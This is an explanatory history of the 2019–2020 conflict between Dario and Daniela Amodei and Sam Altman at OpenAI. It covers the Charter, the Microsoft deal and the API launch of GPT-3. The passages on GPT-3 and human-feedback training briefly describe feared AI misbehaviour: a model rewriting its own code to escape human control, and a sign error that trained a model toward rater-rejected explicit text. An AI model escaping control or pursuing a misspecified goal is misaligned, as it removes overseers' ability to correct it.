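# Accounts of the conflict between Dario and Daniela Amodei and Sam Altman at OpenAI, 2019–2020

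## OpenAI in 2019 and 2020: the people, the structure and the order of events

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco. It aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, and to make it benefit everyone. In 2019 and 2020, Dario Amodei, who directed much of the research, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who came to run safety and policy, fell out with Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder. At the end of 2020 the Amodeis left with nearly a dozen colleagues to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief rivals. Those involved still disagree about what the quarrel was over, and about whether the Amodeis' side was winning, was losing or had already lost its influence when it left.

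### The people

Several of them knew one another before they worked together at OpenAI. Brockman and Daniela Amodei had met at the payments company Stripe. In 2016 she shared a house on San Francisco's Delano Avenue with her brother Dario, then an AI researcher at Google, and her fiancé Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy. Brockman visited often. In a 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin trace the tension between the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic to that house.

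Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016. He was research director when work on language models began, and in 2019 he asked for and got the post of vice president of research. His team launched GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that established OpenAI's reputation in language modeling. When he left, OpenAI (2020) credited him with setting its research direction as "co-leader" with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist.

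Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI in 2018. According to the Wikipedia article *Daniela Amodei*, she managed the team during GPT-2's development and then moved into safety and policy, where she became vice president. Hagey and Jin add that for a time she and the researcher Alec Radford jointly led the language project, the line of research behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. Colleagues who shared the siblings' fear of an AI catastrophe gathered around Dario. They were known at OpenAI as "the pandas", and Dario had worn a panda outfit to his sister's wedding. "The safety group" here means this circle, which did not include everyone who worked on safety at OpenAI.

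Altman and Elon Musk, the lab's main early funder, had co-chaired the original board. Altman took over the leadership when Musk left in February 2018, and by March 2019 he was chief executive. Brockman was at that time chairman of the board and chief technology officer.

Karnofsky held no job at OpenAI but sat on its board. He got the seat in March 2017 through a $30 million grant, payable over three years, from his organisation, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. Karnofsky would oversee safety and governance work with another director, and planned to visit about once a week. It also disclosed that he lived with Dario Amodei and was engaged to Daniela. Karnofsky and Daniela married that August, so her husband was already a director when she joined the staff. He stayed on the board until the autumn of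 2021, most of a year after she had left to start a competitor, Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had since hired him.

### The board and the capped-profit company

Until 2019 OpenAI consisted only of a nonprofit, run by its directors. On 11 March that year OpenAI (2019) announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which took over most of the staff, about 100 people. The subsidiary could sell stakes to investors and offer employees something like start-up equity, because OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power. Under a novel cap on returns, first-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

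Control stayed with the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost money by it. The board could also dismiss the chief executive, a power it used against Altman in November 2023. (The subsidiary has since become a public benefit corporation, under a restructuring that OpenAI's *Our structure* dates to October 2025.)

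The March 2019 announcement lists eight directors on the board: the employees Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and five outsiders, Karnofsky, Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman, Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, compared such announcements with the nonprofit's tax filings and found one discrepancy. The 2019 filing lists Sue Yoon instead of Zilis, who first appears in the 2020 filing. Neither Amodei is on any of the lists. Karnofsky was their only family tie to the board, and his share of the votes shrank as the board grew, by Loeber's count, from four directors just after Musk left to eight a year later.

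Creating the subsidiary did not in itself commit OpenAI to selling anything. In March 2019 the company said it was developing new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to wait until it had built safe AGI before deciding how to earn a return. But in July, when Microsoft invested, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces that statement. By the summer of 2020 OpenAI had a commercial product, a paid interface to its language models.

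### The Charter

The safety group measured these changes against the Charter, OpenAI's public statement of principles from April 2018. In it, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe.

Its most unusual passage is the merge-and-assist clause. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions. If another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

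This commitment is ambitious, but its terms are loose. The Charter doesn't say who decides whether a rival is value-aligned or close enough to building AGI, and it leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". The promise also meant little unless OpenAI stayed legally free to join forces with another organisation, which is why Dario Amodei later fought over the terms of the Microsoft investment. In its March 2019 announcement, OpenAI had partly addressed that worry by declaring itself willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors then received nothing.

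Altman's side could also cite the Charter. Under another of its principles, OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because safety advocacy alone would be insufficient, and staying there requires money. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer keep its merge-and-assist promise to step aside for a safety-conscious rival.

### Strains before 2018

Three earlier episodes recur in later explanations of the split. The first was an argument at the Delano Avenue house in early 2016, before Dario had joined. Brockman held that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Dario and Karnofsky doubted that it was wise to broadcast the most bullish forecasts, and Dario thought the government should hear first. Hagey and Jin report that Brockman came to see this argument, years later, as showing a core difference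 between the two companies. There is also some evidence of the disagreement from the time. Open Philanthropy wrote on its March 2017 grant page that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, but that it no longer knew of any clear disagreement. In its Charter a year later, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. The lab had therefore moved some way towards Dario and Karnofsky's position on openness before the worst of the quarrel.

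In 2017, Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and what each had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 employees were then laid off. One of those laid off later co-founded Anthropic. Dario thought the firings were needlessly cruel, and in early 2018 he and Altman agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever as leaders.

In the autumn of 2017, an ethics and policy adviser whom Dario had hired proposed that OpenAI help coordinate AI companies, and eventually governments. Brockman saw the proposal as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Dario asked which governments would buy it, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. According to Hagey and Jin, Dario considered this close to treason and thought of resigning.

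Accounts differ on how serious the idea was. Hagey and Jin write that it was "briefly batted around". Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in a 2026 New Yorker article that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, cite people involved and documents from the time. They report that executives grew more excited about what staff called the "countries plan" and raised it with at least one potential donor. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told them that Brockman's aim was a "prisoner's dilemma" in which refusing to pay would become dangerous for a country. Brockman replied that he had not been serious.

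Kevin Roose's September 2026 article in The Atlantic drew on five people who knew of the plan. According to Long's (龙) summary of the article in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually seize such a powerful technology, so the lab might as well sell it first. Roose also obtained a December 2017 email in which Dario warned both men that the plan would contribute to an arms race and that OpenAI would lose its moral legitimacy. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

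The email shows that a senior colleague took the plan seriously enough to argue against it in writing at the time, though it doesn't show what Brockman privately intended. Together, the email and Clark's named account make it hard to accept that the lab treated the idea as "not serious". It is less clear why the plan was dropped. Farrow and Marantz connect its end to employees who talked of quitting, while according to Long's summary, Microsoft's funding made it unnecessary. If the talk of quitting did end the plan, staff could still stop a plan they hated in 2017 by threatening to leave.

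### The kinds of evidence

Public documents establish who held which posts, how OpenAI was structured and many of the dates, but accounts of private conversations come mostly from anonymous sources. Hagey and Jin name none of the current and former employees they interviewed. Farrow and Marantz use both named and unnamed witnesses, as well as notes that Dario wrote at the time. Karen Hao and Hagey have each published a book that covers the split, and CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* announced a third, Roose's *The AGI Chronicles*, for October 2026. Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chats, according to QbitAI (量子位), in *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026). The Vietnamese outlet Znews also summarises his findings in *Cuộc đối đầu lớn nhất trong giới AI*. Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI added evidence under oath. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust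 on trial* (2026) mentions testimony by Sutskever and two other former OpenAI figures, Mira Murati and Helen Toner, and KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* mentions Brockman's private journal. The principals have also spoken briefly on the record. Mint's *Why argue with someone you don't trust?* reports that Dario explained to Bloomberg in 2026 that there is no point arguing with someone whose vision you do not share and whom you do not trust. Few people were present for most of these events, and the same ones may have talked to several reporters, so articles that agree may rely on the same witness.

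### Chronology, 2018 to 2021

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Musk leaves the board; Altman steps into the leadership | Loeber; Hagey and Jin |
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes the Charter | Willison |
| 2018 | Daniela Amodei joins OpenAI | *Daniela Amodei* |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces the capped-profit company | OpenAI |
| June 2019 | Dario Amodei objects to a provision on mergers in the Microsoft deal | thezvi |
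| 22 July 2019 | OpenAI announces Microsoft's investment, worth $1 billion | Willison; Long |
| November 2019 | Altman informs the board of Dario's terms as vice president of research | Hagey and Jin |
| Early 2020 | Altman accuses the Amodeis of plotting against him; they deny it | Hagey and Jin |
| March 2020 | Altman asks the executives to write reviews of one another | Hagey and Jin |
| May 2020 | OpenAI introduces GPT-3; its first commercial product follows soon afterwards | OpenAI |
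| 2020 | Dario confides in colleagues and considers moving to DeepMind; the physicist Jared Kaplan suggests a new company | Znews |
| Late 2020 | Daniela leads the exit negotiations; Altman visits Dario and asks him to stay | Hagey and Jin |
| December 2020 | Dario and six colleagues announce their departure at a staff meeting | QbitAI |
| 29 December 2020 | OpenAI makes Dario's departure public and widens Murati's role to cover research | OpenAI |
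| Early 2021 | The group founds Anthropic | Znews |
| Autumn 2021 | Karnofsky leaves OpenAI's board | Loeber |

In public, OpenAI's announcement quoted Dario thanking Altman and wishing everyone well, and Altman looking forward to "a collaborative relationship". In private, according to Roose's account as relayed by QbitAI, the two sides had already bargained over how many employees Dario could take, how long each would refrain from poaching the other's staff, and whether they could criticise each other in public. The departing group code-named these talks "The Divorce". At the staff meeting, Clark had just typed that he loved everyone when OpenAI cut all seven off from the call, their email and their laptops.

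Accounts also differ on how many people left. Roose counts the seven at the meeting, while Hagey and Jin count the two Amodeis and nearly a dozen others. Both can be right if more people resigned in the following weeks. Some reports date the whole departure to 2021, including a November 2023 New York Times article that Willison quotes in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. Anthropic appeared as a company in 2021, but according to OpenAI's announcement, Dario left in December 2020.

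## The two books: what the sides disagreed about

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman, came out on the same day in May 2025. Both cover the Amodeis' departure, and Hao describes in some detail what the safety group wanted OpenAI to do. On Hao's account, Dario Amodei wanted to build bigger language models faster than many of his colleagues did. He fell out with Altman over what the lab should do with those models and over whether he could believe what Altman told him.

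### How Hao and Hagey worked

Hao began covering OpenAI as a reporter at MIT Technology Review and interviewed Dario in 2019, while he still worked at the company. OpenAI declined to cooperate on her book, according to the Wikipedia article *Empire of AI*, and Altman criticised it on social media. Australian Book Review reports that she conducted more than 150 interviews with over ninety current and former OpenAI executives and employees, and saw many private documents.

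In her passages on the split, Hao often identifies speakers only by their position, for instance as "one person who parted with Amodei". *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) describes her sources as people who took part in events or knew of them. Readers often can't tell which kind of source is speaking, and the difference matters a great deal for accounts of a private conversation between two executives.

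Hagey had the access that Hao lacked. The Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* recounts that her book grew out of a profile of Altman that she and Berber Jin wrote for the Wall Street Journal in the spring of 2023. She spoke to Altman, his family and friends, and many of the other main figures. *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, a summary of the book on Pedro Doria's wiki, also lists internal emails and board documents among her materials. It reports that Altman objected to the idea of a biography because it would credit one person with the work of many. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* calls the book "the authorised version", though "no hagiography".

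Hagey and Jin also wrote the 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, so where it agrees with Hagey's book it isn't a second independent source.

Hao told the interviewer Kimball that her phrase "empire of AI" covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because all of them pursue "scale at all costs". She therefore has no obvious interest in vindicating the Amodeis. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* she called the quest for AGI a faith-based idea. This scepticism brings its own slant, because a writer who regards AI catastrophe as a quasi-religious belief will tend to look for other motives in the people who profess it, and Hao finds a struggle for power. Transformer's *Book Review* of both works praised her reporting as exemplary but complained that she dismisses catastrophic risks as speculative.

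Hagey focuses on Altman's character. In the summary of her interview with Keen On America, she describes him as an exceptional salesman who is gifted at persuading others of his vision. The Economist reports that she attributes some of his behaviour to a dislike of conflict and to Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast. Transformer's reviewer thought she was sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word. Her approach makes a falling-out like the one in 2020 look like the result of hasty and evasive management, whereas Hao's makes it look like a contest between rivals for control of the same technology.

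Hao has also had to correct her figure for the water use of a data centre in Chile. In November 2025, after Andy Masley and others had checked the book, she acknowledged overstating it by a factor of 1,000 because of a unit conversion mistake. The mistake is unrelated to what her interviewees told her about OpenAI, but it shows that a very large numerical error could get past the book's checks. Her numbers therefore deserve more caution than her quotations, which her account of the split mostly relies on.

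### Build quickly, release slowly

Dario's interest in language models came partly from safety research. In 2017 one of his teams developed what is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way to train AI systems on human judgements. People compared pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, and the system learned to produce more of what they preferred. The team started by training a simulated figure to do backflips. Dario wanted to try the method on something closer to human values. He told Hao in 2019 that he needed a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation" to do that.

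Alec Radford had just built GPT-1, but it was too weak. He and Dario began working together, with Radford collecting more data while Dario and other safety researchers trained increasingly large models, up to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Meanwhile, another of Dario's teams worked out the "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its number of parameters and the amount of training data and computing power. Dario came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to AGI.

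This was awkward for a lab that had just warned the public about GPT-2's possible dangers. Hao reports that Dario still argued that OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, and that Altman agreed. Dario thought a long lead over other labs would give OpenAI time to make its models safe before anyone else had anything comparable.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the human-feedback method, says another argument for speed circulated at OpenAI in its early days. The argument was that if research went slowly while chips kept improving, somebody could later scale up very suddenly and cause enormous disruption. In *Gods and Demons*, the tenth chapter of her book, Hao lists the term for this, "hardware overhang", as part of the safety community's vocabulary. But a lab that buys more chips gives manufacturers a reason to make more, so the overhang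 may not shrink.

Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips, and Dario wanted to use them all at once to train GPT-3. At the time, a model trained on a few dozen chips counted as large. Many OpenAI researchers doubted that the plan would work, and some argued that growing in smaller steps would be more measured and predictable. Dario would not give way. Ilya Sutskever supported the plan because he wanted to test his own hypothesis about scaling, Brockman because he wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman because he wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. The finished model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Soon after the decision, Dario became vice president of research.

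"Safety against capabilities" is therefore a poor description of the quarrel. The people most worried about catastrophe built the most capable models, and the colleagues who urged caution about the size of GPT-3 opposed Dario's plan. Hao describes Dario's view as "accelerating AI development while throttling AI adoption". She contrasts it with the views of people in the safety community who wanted to slow AI development, and of the later "effective accelerationists", who wanted to speed up both development and adoption. She also points out that scaling laws, code generation and learning from human feedback all began as safety projects before they became the basis of OpenAI's products.

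Two other details are relevant to how seriously the group took the danger. In 2019, while researchers were training GPT-2 on human ratings, a coding error reversed a sign, so that training rewarded the model for text that the raters had marked down. It trained overnight and learned to write sexually explicit text. The researchers, including Dario, described the accident in a paper that September. It did no harm, but to people who feared that a much stronger system might competently pursue the wrong goal, it was a small example of the problem. There were also strategy papers stored on air-gapped computers, which have no network connection. This precaution makes sense if the writers believed that others might steal their plans, whether they feared a catastrophe or just wanted to stay ahead of competitors.

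The precautions seem inconsistent with what the group published, because a lead lasts only while other laboratories don't know how to catch up. The group had been cautious with GPT-2, and Jack Clark held back its code for about nine months. But in January 2020, Dario, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, all later founders of Anthropic, published the scaling laws with other colleagues. The GPT-3 paper followed in May, with Brown and Benjamin Mann, another future founder, as its first two authors. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research in what Hao calls the "Safety clan", left for DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo there, brought from OpenAI, that argued for scaling language models. The group seems to have been much stricter about releasing models than about sharing the ideas behind them, so it is hard to distinguish the Amodeis' side from Altman's on publishing.

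The case for speed also assumed that someone else would soon build such models anyway, which Hao came to believe was wrong. Jeff Dean, the head of research at Google, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders didn't act until ChatGPT appeared. Meta's leaders weren't interested either, and Chinese companies treated large models as one research topic among several. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in his country could have raised $1 billion for such an expensive technology without a clear idea of its use. Hao's evidence suggests that the race was less close in 2019 than Dario's argument required. It can't show how long other laboratories would have waited without GPT-3, and nobody at OpenAI could have known this at the time.

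### GPT-3 and the decision to sell access

In June 2020, a month after introducing GPT-3, OpenAI offered it to customers through an application programming interface (API). Companies could build products on the model but did not receive its weights, the learned numbers they would have needed to run it themselves. This was a compromise between keeping the model secret and releasing it fully. OpenAI kept the model on machines it controlled and could cut off a customer who misused it, which it could not have done if the weights were public.

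The safety group still thought that was too much, too early. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Hao's *Empire of AI*, the group worried most about GPT-3's skill at writing computer code, because a program that could write good code might rewrite its own and escape human control. The group kept asking for tighter controls after the launch, and OpenAI's leaders largely overruled it. The study guide is not reliable on every point (it calls Dario the head of safety, when he was vice president of research), but Hao's own text supports the main claim. She reports a belief among the dissenters that Altman had made the decision to deploy GPT-3 a "foregone conclusion" while leading them to think they still had a say.

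The fear about self-rewriting code looks exaggerated for a model of GPT-3's abilities. A stronger objection follows from Dario's own strategy, since a commercial launch would show competitors that large language models worked and could make money. Hao's reporting partly supports this objection. She writes that the API's launch sparked new interest across the industry, and that GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models. She adds that this interest was lukewarm compared with the frenzy after ChatGPT two years later. The launch reduced OpenAI's lead somewhat, but rivals were slow to take advantage.

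Altman's side had a practical reply, which was that Dario's plan needed ten thousand chips and Microsoft was paying for them. Hao writes that Bill Gates had been the last doubter at Microsoft until April 2019, when a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2. Gates wanted an assistant that could digest books and answer questions about them. An investor who hoped for that was unlikely to keep financing giant models that were never released. Neither side could have built GPT-3 without Microsoft, but the safety group's plan depended on keeping the model off the market.

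Dario won the argument for building the technology quickly but lost the one about restraint in releasing it. Given his view, this was worse than losing both, because he had justified fast development by promising restraint afterwards. Without that restraint, his work had only brought the dangerous technology closer. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao describes a similar feeling more widely among safety-minded people at OpenAI, many of whom came to believe that Altman had co-opted their work and twisted it into something opposed to their values.

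Hagey and Jin don't discuss the API dispute in their 2026 article. They mention GPT-3 as one of the successes that raised Dario's profile, then turn to his complaint that Altman underplayed his contribution. Their main evidence on commerce is a long memo that Dario wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. In it, he distinguished "market companies", which try to improve the world by building and selling products, from "public-good companies", which do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company and wrote that the ideal mix would be 75% public good and 25% market.

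The memo shows that Dario did not object to commerce itself but wanted it to be the smaller part of the business. It is weaker evidence of what he had argued before the API launch, because he wrote it as he was leaving OpenAI and had good reason to contrast it with the company he was about to start.

### Hao's account of "The Divorce"

Hao uses "The Divorce" for the whole split, not only the exit talks. In her account, the group was struggling with its "disempowerment" by 2020, and more than one member, including Dario, had talked to individual directors about Altman's behaviour. Dario then asked Kaplan, a close friend from graduate school who worked part time at OpenAI, whether they needed to keep fighting for better practices there or could leave and do things their own way. He later raised the same idea with Daniela, Clark and a small circle of researchers and engineers who shared his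 views on safety.

In Roose's later version, as Znews summarises it, Kaplan made the suggestion. The discrepancy is small, but it bears on whether Dario planned to run his own laboratory or let friends talk him into it.

What Hao describes next is compatible with both versions. The group concluded that any departure had to happen soon. The scaling laws implied that each generation of models would need far more computing power than the last, so a new company that waited too long would never catch up. "We're on a clock", one of those who left told Hao. In Hao's account, the members had lost influence over release decisions at OpenAI but were confident that they had the skills to compete with it.

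Hao accepts that the founders of Anthropic disagreed with OpenAI about safety, but insists that the split was "also about power", because Dario wanted more control over AI development to pursue it according to his own values. She notes that at Anthropic's company meetings he regularly added "unlike Sam" or "unlike OpenAI" to his updates. In her judgement, Anthropic nevertheless ended up differing from OpenAI only in style, since it too chased scale, kept secrets and talked of cooperation while competing.

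Anthropic's later conduct is only a rough guide to its founders' motives in 2020, because a company's intentions can change under the pressure of competition. Hao's comparison fails on scale. By her own account, Dario had been the strongest advocate of fast scaling at OpenAI, so he broke no promise by continuing at Anthropic. A fairer test is how cautiously Anthropic released what it built, because the two sides had fought about caution in releases.

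Control and safety are also harder to separate than Hao's wording suggests. If a laboratory plans to build a dangerous model quickly and hold it back until it is safe, the plan depends on whoever decides when to release it. If that person tells colleagues what they want to hear and does something else, the plan fails however good the research is. *Gods and Demons* comes close to this reading. Hao writes there that Dario regarded Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal, and his apparent compulsion to win agreement with misleading assurances, as immoral behaviour that could endanger humanity. Dario saw a safety problem in conduct that might pass for ordinary executive manoeuvring in a job other than Altman's. A wish for control follows naturally from this safety argument, although that doesn't rule out ambition as well.

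### "Gaslighting" and "psychological abuse"

The harshest words attributed to the Amodeis come from a single sentence in Hao's book. She writes that the siblings would describe Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". This is second-hand testimony about what they told acquaintances, since Hao is not quoting an interview with either of them or a document they wrote. It is even weaker evidence that Altman behaved that way, because the acquaintances may not have seen any of the conduct themselves.

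A month after the book appeared, Nolan (2025) repeated the phrases in Fortune, in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, correctly crediting Hao but adding no other witness. Nolan presents them as something the Amodeis said after leaving OpenAI, while Hao places them in her account of the months before the departure. The timing matters because remarks made in 2020 would be evidence of how the siblings felt while they still had to work with Altman, whereas remarks made only after they left would be about a competitor.

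Other people reportedly described Altman in similar terms, and their accounts are easy to confuse with the Amodeis'. In December 2023 the Washington Post reported that senior employees had described Altman as psychologically abusive before the board dismissed him that November. The Amodeis had left almost three years earlier. Transformer's review quotes another passage in which Hao says that several senior OpenAI executives had described Altman's behaviour as "abuse and manipulation". These reports make it less likely that the siblings were merely bitter or unusually sensitive, but they don't confirm any particular incident between them and Altman.

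Hagey's evidence from Altman's earlier career is similar but milder. At Loopt, the location-sharing start-up he ran in his twenties, much of the senior management complained to the board that he sometimes said things that weren't true. A partner at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he later led, defended him to Hagey as a moral man who avoids conflict, communicates poorly and sometimes moves so fast "that he breaks trust". That defence and the Amodeis' accusation could describe the same events. When a manager agrees with each person in turn to avoid confrontation, the last to find out feels deceived. But "gaslighting" also implies that he meant to make people doubt their own judgement, and neither author offers direct evidence that he meant to do this to the Amodeis.

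### Where the books agree, and what neither author could see

The two books largely agree on Altman's conduct. Transformer's reviewer found that Hao corroborates, and often expands on, virtually everything in Hagey's book. MIT Technology Review (not a neutral judge, since Hao used to work there and still contributes) concluded that both books portray a man who always gets what he wants, often by manipulating others. Their agreement carries some weight because Altman helped one author and not the other, but it would carry more if readers could rule out that the same former employees had spoken to both.

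The books differ more in how they explain Altman. The Economist suggests that Hagey seems to think the pursuit of superintelligent AI justifies the means, whereas Hao accuses OpenAI of betraying its mission and sees the heads of rival firms as part of the same power struggle. Summaries of Hagey's view also vary. According to Keen On America, she attributes Altman's dismissal in 2023 to tension between safety advocates and commercial interests. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, she argues that the board's deeper concern was with governance and with power it could no longer check. Concerns about safety and governance are also hard to separate in accounts of the 2020 split, because Altman's critics saw the way he made decisions as a danger in itself.

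The wiki's summary of Hagey's prologue also describes a dinner in Los Angeles in November 2023, where the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman that apocalyptic thinking about AI had taken hold inside OpenAI. Altman was unconcerned, and seemed convinced that he had already managed or pushed aside the dissidents he once had to worry about. The summary doesn't name the Amodeis, though they would be obvious candidates. Altman was less secure than he thought, since the board was already preparing to dismiss him.

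Neither author witnessed the conversations in which Altman supposedly misled the safety group, and both published before Farrow and Marantz, Roose, and the trial of Musk's lawsuit revealed more evidence. They could report that Dario felt deceived over the Microsoft deal, but they could not compare his complaint with his own notes from 2019.

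## Private notes and company records: the dispute over the Microsoft deal

Dario Amodei kept private notes while he worked at OpenAI. Tech Brew reports that they run to more than 200 pages. Farrow and Marantz drew on them for their April 2026 New Yorker article. The notes remain private, so outsiders know only the passages the two reporters quoted or paraphrased.

In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview with the New Yorker's editor, David Remnick, Farrow said that he and Marantz had also talked to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and to Altman himself more than a dozen times. Marantz said they had found a pattern of behaviour but no single conclusive piece of evidence. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the phrase they used in print, "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".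 It covers both Amodei's notes and the memos that Sutskever compiled before the board dismissed Altman in 2023.

Many of the alleged deceptions are small, such as Altman supposedly offering the same job to two people. The dispute over Microsoft's 2019 investment is more serious, and company records confirm part of Amodei's account.

### The ranked demands and the veto

While OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft, Dario Amodei gave Altman a list of safety demands, ranked by importance. His top demand was that OpenAI preserve the merge-and-assist clause, its promise to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. According to Tech Brew, the notes show that he had argued for including such a clause in the Charter. Altman agreed to the demand.

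In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. According to Farrow and Marantz's account, quoted by thezvi, Amodei confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei pointed to the text and read it aloud, then made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman told the reporters that he does not remember this.

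The provision did exist. Before the trial of Musk's lawsuit, GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, including an internal OpenAI memo, also dated June 2019, on the approval rights that came with Microsoft's investment. These rights covered "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to its partners, and any merger or dissolution.

Microsoft's power came from the voting rule. Investors in the new subsidiary were limited partners, who supply money but don't run the business. Major decisions needed approval from limited partners who had together contributed more than half of the money. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the total, so no major decision could pass without its approval. The other investors had contributed about $176 million and would have needed to add over $800 million to outvote Microsoft.

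GeekWire warns that the record is partial because Musk's side chose which documents to file as exhibits. But Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, testified that the company's approval rights extended to OpenAI's later conversion into a public benefit corporation, and Microsoft had no reason to help Musk, who was suing it too. So Amodei was right about the contract, and the date of OpenAI's memo fits his account. The memo doesn't show what he and Altman said to each other.

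### Why the veto mattered

The merge-and-assist clause would require OpenAI to stop competing when a rival was close to the most valuable technology in history. OpenAI would badly want to break the clause at that point, since its investors might lose everything. In March 2019 OpenAI had said it was willing to merge despite such losses, but with the veto in place it would first have had to persuade Microsoft to accept them.

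Microsoft's rivalry with Google would have given it a second reason to refuse. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training AI models. Nadella forwarded the email to his chief financial officer, Amy Hood, as a good explanation of why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. Google owned DeepMind, one of the laboratories most likely to reach AGI first. If DeepMind had done so, OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's consent to join forces with it, even though Microsoft was funding OpenAI to catch up with Google.

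Even with the veto, OpenAI could have kept part of its Charter promise to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it. It could have stopped training its own models, or sent the rival advice, without merging with anyone. Microsoft also had no seat on OpenAI's board and "zero voting rights", as Wetter put it, so it could not have ordered OpenAI to keep competing.

OpenAI would have found it much harder to give another laboratory serious help, though. Most of its staff worked for the subsidiary. To move them and their models to another laboratory, OpenAI would probably have had to merge, restructure or dissolve the subsidiary, and Microsoft could block any of these. Microsoft had also obtained a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and exclusive rights to supply its cloud computing. OpenAI could still have stopped competing on its own, but it could no longer promise to bring its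 people and resources to the other laboratory.

Amodei's "eighty per cent" expressed how much of the Charter's value he thought lay in this one clause; it was not a calculation. The veto did not change the wording of the Charter's several other principles, which include commitments to safety research and to the broad distribution of benefits. But Amodei wanted to build powerful models quickly, and the clause was a safeguard against the race this could encourage.

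In Microsoft's defense, large investors commonly ask for a say over mergers and dissolution, because otherwise a company could take their money and then give itself away. Few would invest $1 billion in a laboratory that reserved the right to hand everything to a competitor. Amodei's first demand and Microsoft's investment may have been incompatible from the beginning, in which case Altman's mistake was to agree to both.

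### What Altman may have known

Altman's reported denial has several possible explanations. He may have lied. He may not have known about the provision, since Farrow and Marantz write only that it "had been added", without saying who added it or when. Or he may have known that Microsoft would have approval rights over a list of major decisions but not thought of those rights as a veto on merge-and-assist.

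The June memo makes it less plausible that Altman didn't know about the approval rights, because someone at OpenAI understood them well enough to write them down that month. But it isn't clear whether he had read the memo by the time of the confrontation. He had just agreed to a demand about mergers, so he had a particular reason to check the contract for limits on them. Overlooking such a limit would have been careless, even if he was honest.

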